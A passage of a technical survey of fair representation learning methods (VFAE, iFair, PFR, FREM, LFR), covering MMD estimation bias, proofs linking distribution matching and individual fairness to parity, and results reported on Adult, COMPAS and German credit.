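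Sampling pairs estimates the total loss well but can miss the worst cases, which matter for individual fairness. Suppose an auditor checks a million random pairs from Adult and finds none that breach iFair's tolerance ε. With 95% confidence, at most about three pairs in a million breach it, so some 3,000 of the 1.02 billion pairs could still do so. For the same reason, sampling cannot replace the hard constraints of Dwork and colleagues.

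### Small groups in small batches

In small batches, the pairwise loss has a statistical advantage over the VFAE's penalty, because self-comparisons bias the usual MMD estimate upwards. To see by how much, let κ be the average kernel value between two different people in the same group. In a group with N₀ people, N₀ of the N₀² kernel values are self-comparisons, so the expected average is

$$\frac{1}{N_0} \cdot 1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N_0}\right) \kappa = \kappa + \frac{1 - \kappa}{N_0}$$

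The comparisons between groups have no such error. If the two groups have identical distributions, the true MMD is zero but the expected estimate of its square is

$$\left(\frac{1}{N_0} + \frac{1}{N_1}\right)(1 - \kappa)$$

The random-feature version has the same bias on average. For codes that follow a standard Gaussian in 50 coordinates, with a kernel width of γ = 100, κ is 0.375. The expected estimate is then 0.025 for a batch with 50 people from each group, and 0.069 for a batch with 10 people from a minority and 90 from the majority. Two very large groups would produce a squared MMD of 0.069 if their means were 3.2 standard deviations apart. If those groups were of equal size, a probe could predict a person's group correctly 94% of the time.

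The bias pushes the encoder to bunch codes together, nine times as strongly for the group of 10 as for the group of 90. If the majority's codes keep a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected penalty is lowest when the minority's variance is about 0.79 instead of 1, so the penalty rewards a difference between the groups. The other terms of the VFAE's objective may counteract this. The effect is also smaller with 50 people from each group, where the expected penalty is lowest at a variance of 0.96.

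Omitting the self-comparisons removes the bias, but the estimate can then be negative. Lee and colleagues keep them because their optimisation method uses a penalty that is never negative. Drawing equal numbers from each group reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Random error is also larger in small groups. Lee and colleagues cite a bound for groups of m and n people, which says that the estimated MMD (not squared) differs from the true one by at most

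$$2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \delta \quad \text{with probability at least} \quad 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2 mn}{2(m+n)}\right)$$

With 15,000 and 30,000 people in the two groups, the error is below 0.06 with 95% probability. With 10 and 90 people, the bound on the error is 1.75, which is uninformative because an MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed 1.42. If the minority makes up only 1% of the data, 37% of random batches of 100 contain none of its members, and the program cannot compute the penalty for those batches.

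A pairwise loss remains unbiased in all these cases, but it gives a small group little weight. In a batch of 100 with 10 minority members, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are between two minority members, while 4,005 are between two majority members.

### Many groups

Having more groups barely increases the VFAE's computation, because the same 10,000 kernel values serve every comparison. The problem is that each group has fewer people in the batch. Take K groups of equal size with identical distributions, in a batch of M people. The VFAE compares each group with everyone together, and the expected sum of the estimates is

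$$\frac{K(K-1)}{M}(1 - \kappa)$$

For a batch of 100, the bias summed over groups is 0.02(1 − κ) with two groups and 0.9(1 − κ) with ten. Combining two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands gives 40 groups averaging 2.5 people each, and the sum rises to 15.6(1 − κ). Larger batches reduce this bias, and random features begin to save time at those larger sizes.

The number of groups does not appear in iFair's loss, because the target distances leave out the sensitive columns. The cost is therefore the same whether those columns hold two values or a thousand.

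### Continuous sensitive variables

The VFAE can use a continuous variable such as age only after someone divides it into bands. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, avoid the bands by using information from people with similar values of the variable. Their method, FREM, trains an encoder and a predictor together, without a decoder.

FREM is based on *integral probability metrics*. Such a metric is the largest gap between two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen set, and MMD is one example. FREM measures how far the distribution of codes at each value of s is from the overall distribution, and averages this distance over s:

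$$\text{EIPM}(z; s) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\text{IPM}(P_{z \mid s}, P_z)\right]$$

To estimate the distance at person i's age, the program gives every other person j a weight wᵢⱼ that falls as the age difference grows. For someone aged 40, with a Gaussian weighting and a bandwidth of five years, three others aged 41, 45 and 70 would get weights of 0.62, 0.38 and almost zero. The program then compares the codes under these weights with the codes under equal weights. With MMD as the metric, the estimate is

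$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \left[ \sum_{j,k \ne i} A_{ij} A_{ik} \, k(z_j, z_k) \right]^{1/2}, \qquad A_{ij} = w_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}$$

This contains a sum over pairs for every person, so its cost grows with the cube of n. On all of Adult, it would have about 92 trillion terms. A batch of 100 has 980,100 terms, and computing them still takes less work than running networks of the VFAE's size. Kong and colleagues chose MMD because other common metrics, such as the Wasserstein distance, would require a separate numerical maximisation for each person.

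Smoothing over age also increases the amount of data needed for an accurate estimate. A small bandwidth leaves few people with substantial weight, while a large one blurs real differences between ages. Kong and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5) with the best bandwidth, apart from factors that depend on the chosen set of functions. The usual rate for a fixed number of groups is n^(−1/2). At these rates, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of four times. The rate does not get worse as the code gets longer, because the smoothing applies only to s.

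In simulations with 100 people, Kong and colleagues found that dividing s into bands estimated the true distance less accurately than smoothing did, and that the bias grew as the number of bands rose from two to four. The MMD formula is biased in small groups, which would have this effect.

They also compared the approaches on Adult, with age as the sensitive variable s, and on the crime data, with the Black share of each community's population as s. Their main measure of unfairness was the average absolute difference between the mean prediction at each value of s and the overall mean. FREM gave a better trade-off between this gap and accuracy than three methods that split s into two categories. On Adult, the gap for those methods stopped falling at a certain level, probably because matching two broad age bands does not limit differences within each band.

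An MMD penalty with more bands did not match FREM either, and it stopped improving beyond ten bands on Adult and three on the crime data. FREM handles only one continuous variable at a time, and Kong and colleagues leave combinations such as age with income or age with sex to future work.

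## What can be proved about fairness

If two groups' codes have exactly the same distribution, every predictor that uses only the codes satisfies demographic parity. If an encoder preserves the distances between people, every sufficiently smooth predictor gives similar people similar predictions. Neither guarantee implies the other. Training achieves both conditions only approximately, and a small MMD or a small average change in distance guarantees much less than a value of exactly zero.

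### Identical distributions

Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of codes in the two groups, and let h(z) be the probability that a predictor approves someone with code z. The demographic parity gap is then

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[h(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[h(z)] \right|$$

An MMD of zero closes this gap if the kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that only identical distributions have identical average features. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) gives the Gaussian and Matérn kernels as common examples. The proof has three steps.

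1. If the MMD is zero, the two groups have the same average features.
2. Because the kernel is characteristic, P₀ and P₁ are the same distribution.
3. Both expectations therefore average the same function over the same distribution, so they are equal.

The proof holds for any h, including a large neural network or a predictor designed to discriminate. But h must not receive any other input that is linked to s. A predictor given the code and the applicant's sex can approve all the men, and one given the code and a postcode can partly do the same.

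Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) impose parity on the codes for this reason in *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*. They also study whether parity carries over to new tasks, each with its own population. They show that when one encoder learns from T tasks drawn at random, its expected squared MMD on a new task exceeds the average on the training tasks by a term of order √(r/T), where r is the code length, so halving this term takes four times as many tasks.

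### A small MMD is not enough

Suppose everyone in one group has the code 0 and everyone in the other has the code 0.01. With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²),

$$\text{MMD}^2 = 1 + 1 - 2e^{-0.01^2} \approx 0.0002$$

A predictor that approves every code above 0.005 approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the gap between their approval rates is 1, the largest possible.

The penalty would have almost no effect on these perfectly separable codes during training, because their squared MMD is only 0.000002 with the kernel width of 100 used earlier. Small-batch bias gave the two identical, and so perfectly fair, groups of 50 people in the earlier example an expected squared MMD of 0.025, so their penalty would be more than 10,000 times as large.

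A different kernel would not solve the problem. *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (2017) proves that when there are infinitely many possible codes, no characteristic kernel can reliably distinguish distributions that are far apart in total variation.

Users often rescale codes before training a predictor, as *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) points out, and this can also make the difference between the groups visible. If two groups of equal size have codes 0 and 0.01, standardising turns the codes into −1 and 1 and raises the squared MMD to 1.96.

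### Why total variation covers every predictor

The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For a yes-or-no predictor, approval is one such event, so the parity gap cannot exceed this distance. A predictor that outputs a probability h(z) is equivalent to one that draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose h(z) is above it. The bound holds for each threshold and therefore for their average. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derive the same result from the general rule that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

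The bound is tight, because a predictor that approves only the codes that are more common in one group attains it. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) shows that the best possible probe has a *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracies in the two groups, of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. If the best possible probe reaches 55%, no predictor can have a gap above 0.10. If a trained probe reaches 55%, this shows only that the total variation distance is at least 0.10, so certifying a maximum gap from held-out data requires further argument.

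A small total variation distance limits the difference between approval rates but not their ratio, which US employment guidelines use in their "80 percent rule". For example, if 1% of men and no women have a certain code, the distance can be as low as 0.01, but a predictor that approves only that code approves no women. *Provably Fair Representations* shows that limiting the ratio requires a limit on how strongly any single code indicates one group. If the groups are equal in size and no code makes a person more than 55% likely to be a man, women's approval rate is at least 0.45/0.55, or 82%, of men's.

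### Why MMD covers only smooth predictors

By its definition as a maximum, the MMD limits the gap for every function with a kernel norm of at most 1. Multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its gap and its norm by the same amount, so

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[h(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[h(z)] \right| \le \|h\|_k \cdot \text{MMD}(P_0, P_1)$$

The norm ‖h‖ₖ is large if h varies sharply, and the kernel determines what counts as sharp, as *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) explains. For example, a predictor that approves the code z with probability exp(−(z − 1)²) has norm 1. For the codes 0 and 0.01, its gap is therefore at most the MMD, which is √0.0002, or about 0.014. The actual gap is about 0.007. A hard threshold has no finite norm under a Gaussian kernel, so the inequality does not limit its gap.

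MMD and total variation are integral probability metrics, as *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains, and differ only in the set of functions each uses. Another is the *earthmover distance*, the smallest average distance that codes must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) gives the equivalent definition in terms of functions.

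| Distance | Functions whose averages it compares | Value for the codes 0 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | All functions with values from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| MMD | Functions with a kernel norm of at most 1 | 0.014 |
| Earthmover | Functions with a slope of at most 1 | 0.01 |

Oneto and colleagues prove a version of the MMD bound for predictors that compute a score v·z, a weighted sum of the code's coordinates:

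$$\text{MMD}(\text{scores}) \le C_v \cdot \text{MMD}(\text{codes}), \qquad C_v = \sup_{\|g\| \le 1} \| g(v \cdot z) \|_k$$

Here g is any function of the score with norm at most 1 under a second kernel, which measures differences between scores. C_v is the largest norm such a g can have as a function of the code. If both kernels are linear, C_v is the length of v, so the groups' mean scores differ by at most that length times the distance between their mean codes.

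Oneto and colleagues state that the lemma controls unfairness only if C_v is bounded. With a Gaussian kernel on codes of two or more coordinates, it is unbounded, because every function with a finite norm under that kernel tends to zero in every direction, while g(v·z) stays constant in directions perpendicular to v. The lemma also applies only to the score, not to decisions made by applying a cut-off to it. If everyone in one group scores 0 and everyone in the other scores 0.01, a cut-off between those scores still gives a gap of 1 between the groups' decision rates.

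### What the autoencoder's noise adds

The VFAE makes predictions from a random code drawn from each person's cloud. If every cloud has a standard deviation of 1, the two groups' codes in the example follow Gaussian distributions centred on 0 and 0.01. Their total variation distance is

$$2\Phi(0.005) - 1 \approx 0.004$$

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. No predictor that sees one random code per person can now have a gap above 0.4 percentage points, whereas without noise a threshold had a gap of 100.

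More generally, two clouds of this kind with centres δ apart have a total variation distance of at most 0.4δ. Averaging this bound over the best matching of centres between the groups shows that the groups' total variation distance is at most 0.4 times the earthmover distance between their centres. Noise also helps the MMD penalty by making the distributions smoother. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) restates Vayer and Gribonval's result that a small MMD does imply a small earthmover distance if both distributions have sufficiently regular densities.

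The protection depends on how people use the model. If a predictor receives the cloud centres, its inputs are again 0 and 0.01. If it averages 10,000 random codes per person, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the total variation distance rises to 0.38.

The encoder can also learn to make its clouds smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the two clouds barely overlap. However, this raises the KL divergence by 6.4 for each person and coordinate, so training would favour clouds this small only if they improved reconstruction by more than that.

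### How the KL term limits information about s

The *mutual information* I(z; s) measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about s. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, prove that the average KL term of the autoencoder is an upper bound on it:

$$I(z; s) \le I(z; x, s) = \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(q(z \mid x, s) \,\|\, p(z)) - \text{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)) \le \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(q(z \mid x, s) \,\|\, p(z))$$

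Here q(z) is the average of the encoder's distributions over codes for all individuals. The first inequality holds because a code cannot contain more information about s than about the record and s together. The last inequality follows from dropping a KL divergence, which is never negative.

A limit on information is not yet a limit on the parity gap. *Controllable Guarantees* supplies the missing step with a theorem that covers any classifier of the codes. A simpler version follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation. If π is one group's share of the population, then

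$$\text{TV}(P_0, P_1) \le \sqrt{\frac{I(z; s)}{2\pi(1 - \pi)}}$$

For groups of equal size, the right-hand side is √(2I). The noisy codes centred on 0 and 0.01 have an average KL term of 0.000025, which limits the total variation distance to at most 0.007. The true distance is 0.004. The formula in *Controllable Guarantees* is about twice as loose, because the proof bounds the gap by twice the total variation distance.

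In 2017, *Provably Fair Representations* proved a bound on parity gaps using the uncertainty about s that remains once z is known. The 2021 paper proves a similar bound and presents its theorem as the first to show that limiting mutual information limits parity gaps. For groups of equal size, the 2017 bound also falls to zero as the mutual information does. With a 90–10 split, it never falls below 0.89, even if z contains no information about s, so the 2021 theorem is a substantial improvement.

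The KL bound is usually too loose to help with useful codes. With groups of equal size, it permits a gap of 1 once the average KL term reaches 0.5, and a code that describes a person in any detail has a much larger KL term. Tightening the bound also removes useful information about the record, so Song and colleagues add an adversary that estimates I(z; s) more closely. This estimate is a true upper bound only if the adversary is optimal. In the VFAE with labels, the target for z₁ depends on y, so the corresponding terms limit only information beyond what the label reveals.

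Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *SoFaiR*, replace the inequality with an equation for the best encoders that see only the record:

$$I(z; s) = R + D - H(x \mid s)$$

R is the information the code contains about the record, D is the uncertainty about the record that remains once z and s are known, and H(x | s) is the uncertainty when only s is known. Suppose H(x | s) is 10 bits, R is 6 bits and D is 4.5 bits. Given s, the code removes only 5.5 bits of uncertainty about the record, so the other 0.5 bits in the code are information about s. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that beyond a certain level of compression, the best encoder produces a code that is independent of s.

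### What preserved distances guarantee

Suppose an iFair encoder meets its definition for two people, so that encoding changes the distance between them by at most ε. Suppose also that the predictor is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between codes. Then

$$|h(z_i) - h(z_j)| \le L \, d(z_i, z_j) \le L \left( d(x_i^*, x_j^*) + \epsilon \right)$$

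With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, two people at distance 0.1 have approval probabilities that differ by at most 0.075. If they differ only in sex, the difference is at most 0.025. The proof uses only the half of iFair's definition that limits how far encoding may move people apart.

The downstream user controls L. For logistic regression with Euclidean distances, L is a quarter of the length of the weight vector, so a weight vector of length 2 gives L = 0.5. Like the MMD bound, this guarantee covers only smooth predictors, because a hard cut-off has no finite L.

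Training reduces only the sum of squared changes, so it does not enforce the tolerance ε on every pair. If the mean squared change is 0.0001, up to 4% of pairs, or about 41 million in Adult, could have changes of 0.05 or more.

A guarantee is also difficult to give for new applicants, because the loss contains no pair that includes them. It would need a limit on the largest change in the training data, a limit on how sharply the encoder can vary, and a similar person in the training data for each applicant. The data has 101 columns, so many applicants may have no close match.

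*Provably Fair Representations* gives an approximate guarantee of individual fairness for most pairs of people, provided the representation has the same columns as the original records. Suppose encoding moves all but 1% of people by at most ε, and a decision rule that is individually fair on the original records is applied to the codes. If encoding moves two people by at most ε each, the distance between them grows by at most 2ε, so their outcomes can differ by at most their original distance plus 2ε. This holds for at least 98% of random pairs. The result gives some formal support to LFR's use of reconstruction as a proxy for individual fairness.

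### Why neither guarantee implies the other

Suppose half the women and half the men are qualified. An encoder gives qualified women the code 1 and unqualified women the code 0, but swaps the two codes for men. Both groups have the same distribution of codes, so the MMD is zero and every predictor that uses only the code satisfies demographic parity. But a man and a woman with identical qualifications always get different codes. A predictor that approves code 1 accepts every qualified woman and every unqualified man.

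The VFAE's reconstruction term does not discourage such a swap, because the decoder also receives s and can reverse it. Without labels, no other term discourages it either. For example, if both groups' codes follow the standard Gaussian, changing the sign of every man's code and adapting the networks to match leaves both the bound and the penalty unchanged. With labels, the swap makes the outcome harder to predict from the code, so the classification term penalises it.

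The swap also violates equalized odds as badly as possible, with a true-positive rate of 1 for women and 0 for men. Shen and colleagues point out that perfectly matched codes allow this. They prove that seven group criteria, including equalized odds, hold approximately if the groups' codes nearly match and the codes also predict the outcome well. The example fails the second condition, because the code alone predicts who is qualified no better than chance.

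Zhao and Gordon similarly show that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the unpredictability of the outcome, the total variation distance, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for the two groups. Matching the codes helps if the same code implies the same outcome in both groups. After the swap, the best rules are opposites, and the predictor that approves code 1 is always right about women and always wrong about men.

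For the opposite failure, suppose the women's records are 0 and 1, the men's are 3 and 4, and the encoder leaves them unchanged, which preserves every distance. A predictor can refuse everyone at or below 1, approve everyone at or above 3, and raise the approval probability steadily between 1 and 3. This predictor is Lipschitz with L = 0.5, so it satisfies the guarantee for individuals, but it refuses all the women and approves all the men.

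### When individual fairness gives approximate parity

The second example works because the groups are far apart. Dwork and colleagues show that if a decision rule satisfies their Lipschitz condition, its parity gap is at most the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the average distance within pairs when women are matched with men to make that average as small as possible. Under the Lipschitz condition, the outcomes within a pair differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance within pairs.

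For example, suppose three women have 1, 2 and 6 years of experience and three men have 2, 4 and 6. Matching them in order gives differences of 1, 2 and 0 years, which average 1 year. If one year counts as a distance of 0.05, no individually fair rule can have a gap above 0.05.

The same argument works for an encoder that changes distances by at most ε, followed by an L-Lipschitz predictor. If W is the earthmover distance between the groups' records without the sensitive attributes, then

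$$\text{parity gap} \le L(W + \epsilon)$$

In the example with records 0, 1, 3 and 4, W is 3 and ε is 0. A predictor with L = 0.1 can have a gap of at most 0.3, but at L = 0.5 the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Zhao proves a related result for predictions of numerical outcomes: individual fairness keeps the groups' error rates close if the earthmover distance between the groups is small.

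Dwork and colleagues show that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule satisfies individual fairness and has a gap equal to the earthmover distance, so individual fairness cannot guarantee a smaller gap.

When the groups are far apart, requiring both parity and the Lipschitz condition can leave a lender almost no room to treat people differently. Dwork and colleagues describe a protected group that makes up 10% of the population, nearly all of whom have low credit scores, alongside an equal number of other people with low scores. Parity requires the lender to give the protected group the same mix of offers as the mostly high-scoring majority. Under the Lipschitz condition, the other low scorers must then be treated similarly, so everyone gets nearly the same mix. Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity between the groups and applying the Lipschitz condition only within each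 group.

*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) finds a conflict even without such clusters. Among predictors that satisfy parity, the one with the smallest squared error breaks the Lipschitz condition for every value of L. This result holds under two assumptions, one of which is that the unconstrained predictor violates parity.

### The price of parity

Demographic parity also limits accuracy when the groups differ in their *base rates*, the shares of people with a positive outcome. Zhao and Gordon prove that, under parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

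Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates and let r be the approval rate that both groups share under parity. Perfect decisions would approve a share p₀ of the first group. Each error changes the number of approvals by one, so moving the rate from p₀ to r takes an error rate of at least |p₀ − r|. The same holds for the second group, and therefore

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |p_0 - r| + |r - p_1| \ge |p_0 - p_1|$$

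The lender who approved 45 men and 45 women meets this bound exactly. The base rates were 0.60 and 0.30, and the lender made 15 errors per 100 people in each group.

In the version of Adult that Zhao and Gordon use, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. Under parity, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. Men make up 67.3% of the data, so overall accuracy is highest when all the errors are about women. The overall error rate would then be 6.4%, but 19.7% of decisions about women would be wrong. A designer who looks only at overall accuracy could therefore greatly underestimate the error rate for women.

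When parity is only approximate, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the size of the remaining gap. With a gap of 0.10 on Adult, the error rates must add up to at least 0.097. The total variation distance between the groups' codes gives a similar bound for every predictor that uses the codes. If that distance is 0.05, the error rates of any such predictor must add up to at least 0.147.

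Zhao extends the result to numerical outcomes. If the average outcome is 0.2 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the groups' mean absolute errors under parity must add up to at least 0.3.

These are minimum errors, and real predictors make others. Income predictors on Adult are usually wrong about 15% to 20% of the time even without parity, so the accuracy they would lose under parity cannot be worked out from the theorem and has to be measured in experiments. Errors in the theorem are also defined relative to the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, some of the "errors" a lender must make to achieve parity may be correct decisions.

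## What the methods' own authors measured

In the original experiments, the VFAE hid the sensitive variable better than LFR, and iFair made predictions more consistent among similar people. On two of its three datasets, PFR did best at giving linked pairs the same outcome. All three papers test LFR, but no published test seems to compare the VFAE with iFair or PFR.

### The VFAE on three fairness datasets

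Louizos and colleagues used the Adult, German credit and Heritage Health data, with the splits that Zemel and colleagues used for LFR. They compared the VFAE with the original records, their own implementation of LFR with 50 prototypes, and the "VAE", which is the VFAE without its MMD penalty. For each, they measured how well logistic regression and a random forest could predict s, how accurately a model could predict y, and how much the predictions of y differed between the groups.

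They measured the difference between the groups' predictions in two ways. *Discrimination* is the demographic parity gap. The second measure compares the groups' average predicted probabilities instead of their yes-or-no predictions, and the two results can differ widely. If a model gives every man a 51% chance of a high income and every woman 49%, a cut-off at 50% gives a discrimination score of 1, but the average probabilities differ by only 0.02. If the chances are 40% for men and 10% for women, nobody passes the cut-off and discrimination is zero, but the averages differ by 0.30.

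On Adult, LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination. However, the random forest could still recover s from LFR's codes, and Louizos and colleagues concluded that the VFAE removed s best while keeping most of the information about income. Adding the MMD penalty made both discrimination measures considerably lower for the VFAE than for the VAE.

In their experiment on Adult, Zemel and colleagues found that the groups' average probabilities of assignment to any prototype differed by at most 0.0027, and they concluded that the code retained essentially no information about s. The random forest could use patterns that these averages miss, whereas LFR's own linear predictor could not. This helps explain how LFR's decisions showed little discrimination even though its code still contained information about s. That information might not matter to a lender who uses only LFR's built-in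 predictor, but it should matter to a data owner who releases the codes to unknown users. For this reason, *10 Years of Fair Representations* recommends testing both the decisions and the code.

Louizos and colleagues showed these results as bar charts. *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness* (2022) lists the VFAE's published accuracies for two of the datasets, alongside the accuracy of always guessing the larger class.

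| Dataset | Accuracy on y: VFAE | Accuracy on y: always guessing | Accuracy on s: VFAE | Accuracy on s: always guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| German credit | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

On both datasets the probe did no better than guessing. The VFAE's advantage in predicting y was small, particularly on German credit, where accuracy measured on a test set of 300 people would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The probes could not recover s from any method's codes on that dataset, but LFR's predictions still showed more discrimination than the VAE's or the VFAE's. The MMD penalty lowered discrimination there too, with little change in accuracy.

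On Heritage Health, every classifier appeared to predict "no" for everyone, so accuracy and discrimination are almost uninformative. The probes were more useful, since both could recover s from the VAE's codes but only the random forest beat chance on the codes of the VFAE and LFR.

Louizos and colleagues name age as s for Adult but colour their plot by sex. The majority shares in the table also help to settle which variable was used. *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (2019) repeats their description but gives the larger group in Adult as 67% of the data, the share of men. For German credit, the 81% matches the larger group's share when age is split at 25, while a split at 30 gives 60%. The published numbers therefore fit sex for Adult and age for German credit, as in the LFR paper.

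The plot uses t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together where possible. Men and women form visible clusters in the original records, and also in the codes of a model with neither the separate input s nor the MMD penalty. In the codes of a model with both, the groups are practically indistinguishable. The plot is weaker evidence than the probes, because a difference that exists in fifty dimensions may not show in two.

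### Faces and product reviews

Louizos and colleagues also tested the VFAE on problems where s is a nuisance variable unrelated to fairness. One task, which Li and colleagues had used earlier, was to recognise people in the Extended Yale B photographs, with s as one of five lighting directions.

| Input | Random forest on lighting | Logistic regression on lighting | Accuracy on identity |
|---|---|---|---|
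| Original images | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.78 |
| VFAE codes | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.846 |

Li and colleagues' network had reached an accuracy of 0.82 on identity. Removing s can improve accuracy here because the lighting is unrelated to who is in the picture, whereas sex and recorded income are correlated in Adult. Some of the improvement over the original images may come from the difference in classifiers, since that baseline was a logistic regression on the pixels and the VFAE trains a neural network to recognise faces. Neither Li and colleagues nor Louizos and colleagues had a validation set for this dataset.

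A good deal of information about the lighting also remained. Logistic regression identified the lighting direction 56.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing if the five directions were equally common. Louizos and colleagues describe the random forest as the more powerful probe, but it was less accurate here, so using it alone would have underestimated how much information remained.

The other experiment used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. The model used labelled reviews of one product type to learn to predict whether reviews of another type were positive, with product type as s. Each ordered pair of types was a separate task, giving 12 in total. Louizos and colleagues compared their model's accuracies with published ones for the Domain Adversarial Neural Network (DANN), which trains its features so that a second network cannot predict the product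 type from them.

The VFAE was more accurate than DANN on 9 of the 12 tasks, averaging 78.4% against DANN's 76.3%. Its largest gain was 5.9 points, from books to electronics, and its largest loss was 0.7 points. Logistic regression identified the product type from the VFAE's codes 56% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%, and was again more accurate than the random forest on every task. Louizos and colleagues note that removing all information about the product type does not guarantee better sentiment predictions.

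### iFair on synthetic data

Lahoti and colleagues first compared iFair with LFR on 100 artificial people, each with two numerical attributes, an outcome and a protected attribute. They made three versions of the data that differed only in who belonged to the protected group. In one, membership was random with a probability of 0.3, and in the other two it depended on the first or the second numerical attribute.

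iFair's codes stayed nearly the same across the three versions, while LFR's changed markedly. This follows from the two objectives, since only LFR's compares the groups. iFair also had better accuracy, consistency and equality of opportunity, and LFR had better statistical parity. Lahoti and colleagues infer that accuracy conflicts less with individual fairness than with group fairness. The evidence for this is thin, since the study had only 100 points and they chose the settings of both methods to maximise individual fairness, which LFR pursues only indirectly.

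### iFair on real data

Lahoti and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each representation of COMPAS, Adult (which they call Census) and German credit. They measured consistency with each person's ten nearest neighbours. The table gives results for the settings they chose by the harmonic mean of AUC and consistency, an average that is high only if both are high. The parity gap is one minus the paper's parity score.

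| Dataset | Representation | Accuracy | AUC | Consistency | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Original records | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS | LFR | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS | iFair-b | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Adult | Original records | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Adult | LFR | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Adult | iFair-b | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
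| German credit | Original records | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| German credit | LFR | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| German credit | iFair-b | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

Compared with the original records, iFair-b raised consistency by 6% on COMPAS, 3.3% on Adult and 9% on German credit. Accuracy fell by 10%, 7% and 1.3% respectively. These are relative changes. The 6% rise in consistency on COMPAS, for example, is 5 percentage points.

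The drop in accuracy understates how much predictive power iFair-b lost. On each dataset, the original records gave an AUC above the 0.5 of random guessing, and iFair-b lost a little under half of that margin. On Adult, its accuracy of 78% was two percentage points better than predicting a low income for everyone. High consistency can also come from nearly uniform predictions. When Lahoti and colleagues tuned LFR for consistency alone on Adult, it had a consistency of 1.00 and an AUC of 0.51.

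Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair is more consistent than LFR at equal or better utility. This holds on COMPAS, but on Adult LFR's AUC was 11 points higher than iFair-b's and its consistency only 1 point lower. The harmonic mean they used for tuning is also higher for the original records than for iFair-b, at 0.73 against 0.70 on COMPAS and 0.83 against 0.77 on Adult, with a gap of about 0.02 on German credit. Choosing iFair on these results therefore requires valuing a point of consistency more than a point of AUC.

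The parity gap shrank on all three datasets, although iFair does not aim for this. Lahoti and colleagues explain that codes with less information about s indirectly help group fairness. The exception to this improvement in group fairness is equality of opportunity on Adult, where iFair-b's score fell from 0.90 to 0.78. Using a logistic-regression probe, they also found much less information about s in iFair's codes than in records without the sensitive column. They did not try a random forest, the probe that had revealed information about s in LFR's codes on Adult.

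Two further experiments ranked people for 57 job searches on Xing and listings for 43 searches on Airbnb. On Xing, consistency rose from 0.93 to 1.00, but Kendall's tau, which measures agreement with the target ranking, fell from 1.00 to 0.57. On Airbnb, consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.80 and tau fell from 0.53 to 0.45. The share of protected candidates in the top ten on Xing barely changed, at about 31%. When Lahoti and colleagues processed iFair's output with FA\*IR, a method that enforces a minimum share at every position, they could reach any share they required.

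### PFR against iFair and LFR

In the PFR experiments, Lahoti and colleagues measured two kinds of consistency:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} |\hat y_i - \hat y_j| \, W_{ij}}{\sum_{i \ne j} W_{ij}}$$

This measure resembles yNN when W comes from the neighbour graph. With the fairness graph, it measures whether equally deserving people get the same prediction. In the earlier example, Anna and Carla are neighbours, and a fairness edge links Carla to Ben. A model that approves Carla and Ben but refuses Anna scores 1 on the fairness graph and 0 on the neighbour graph. If it also refuses Carla, the scores swap.

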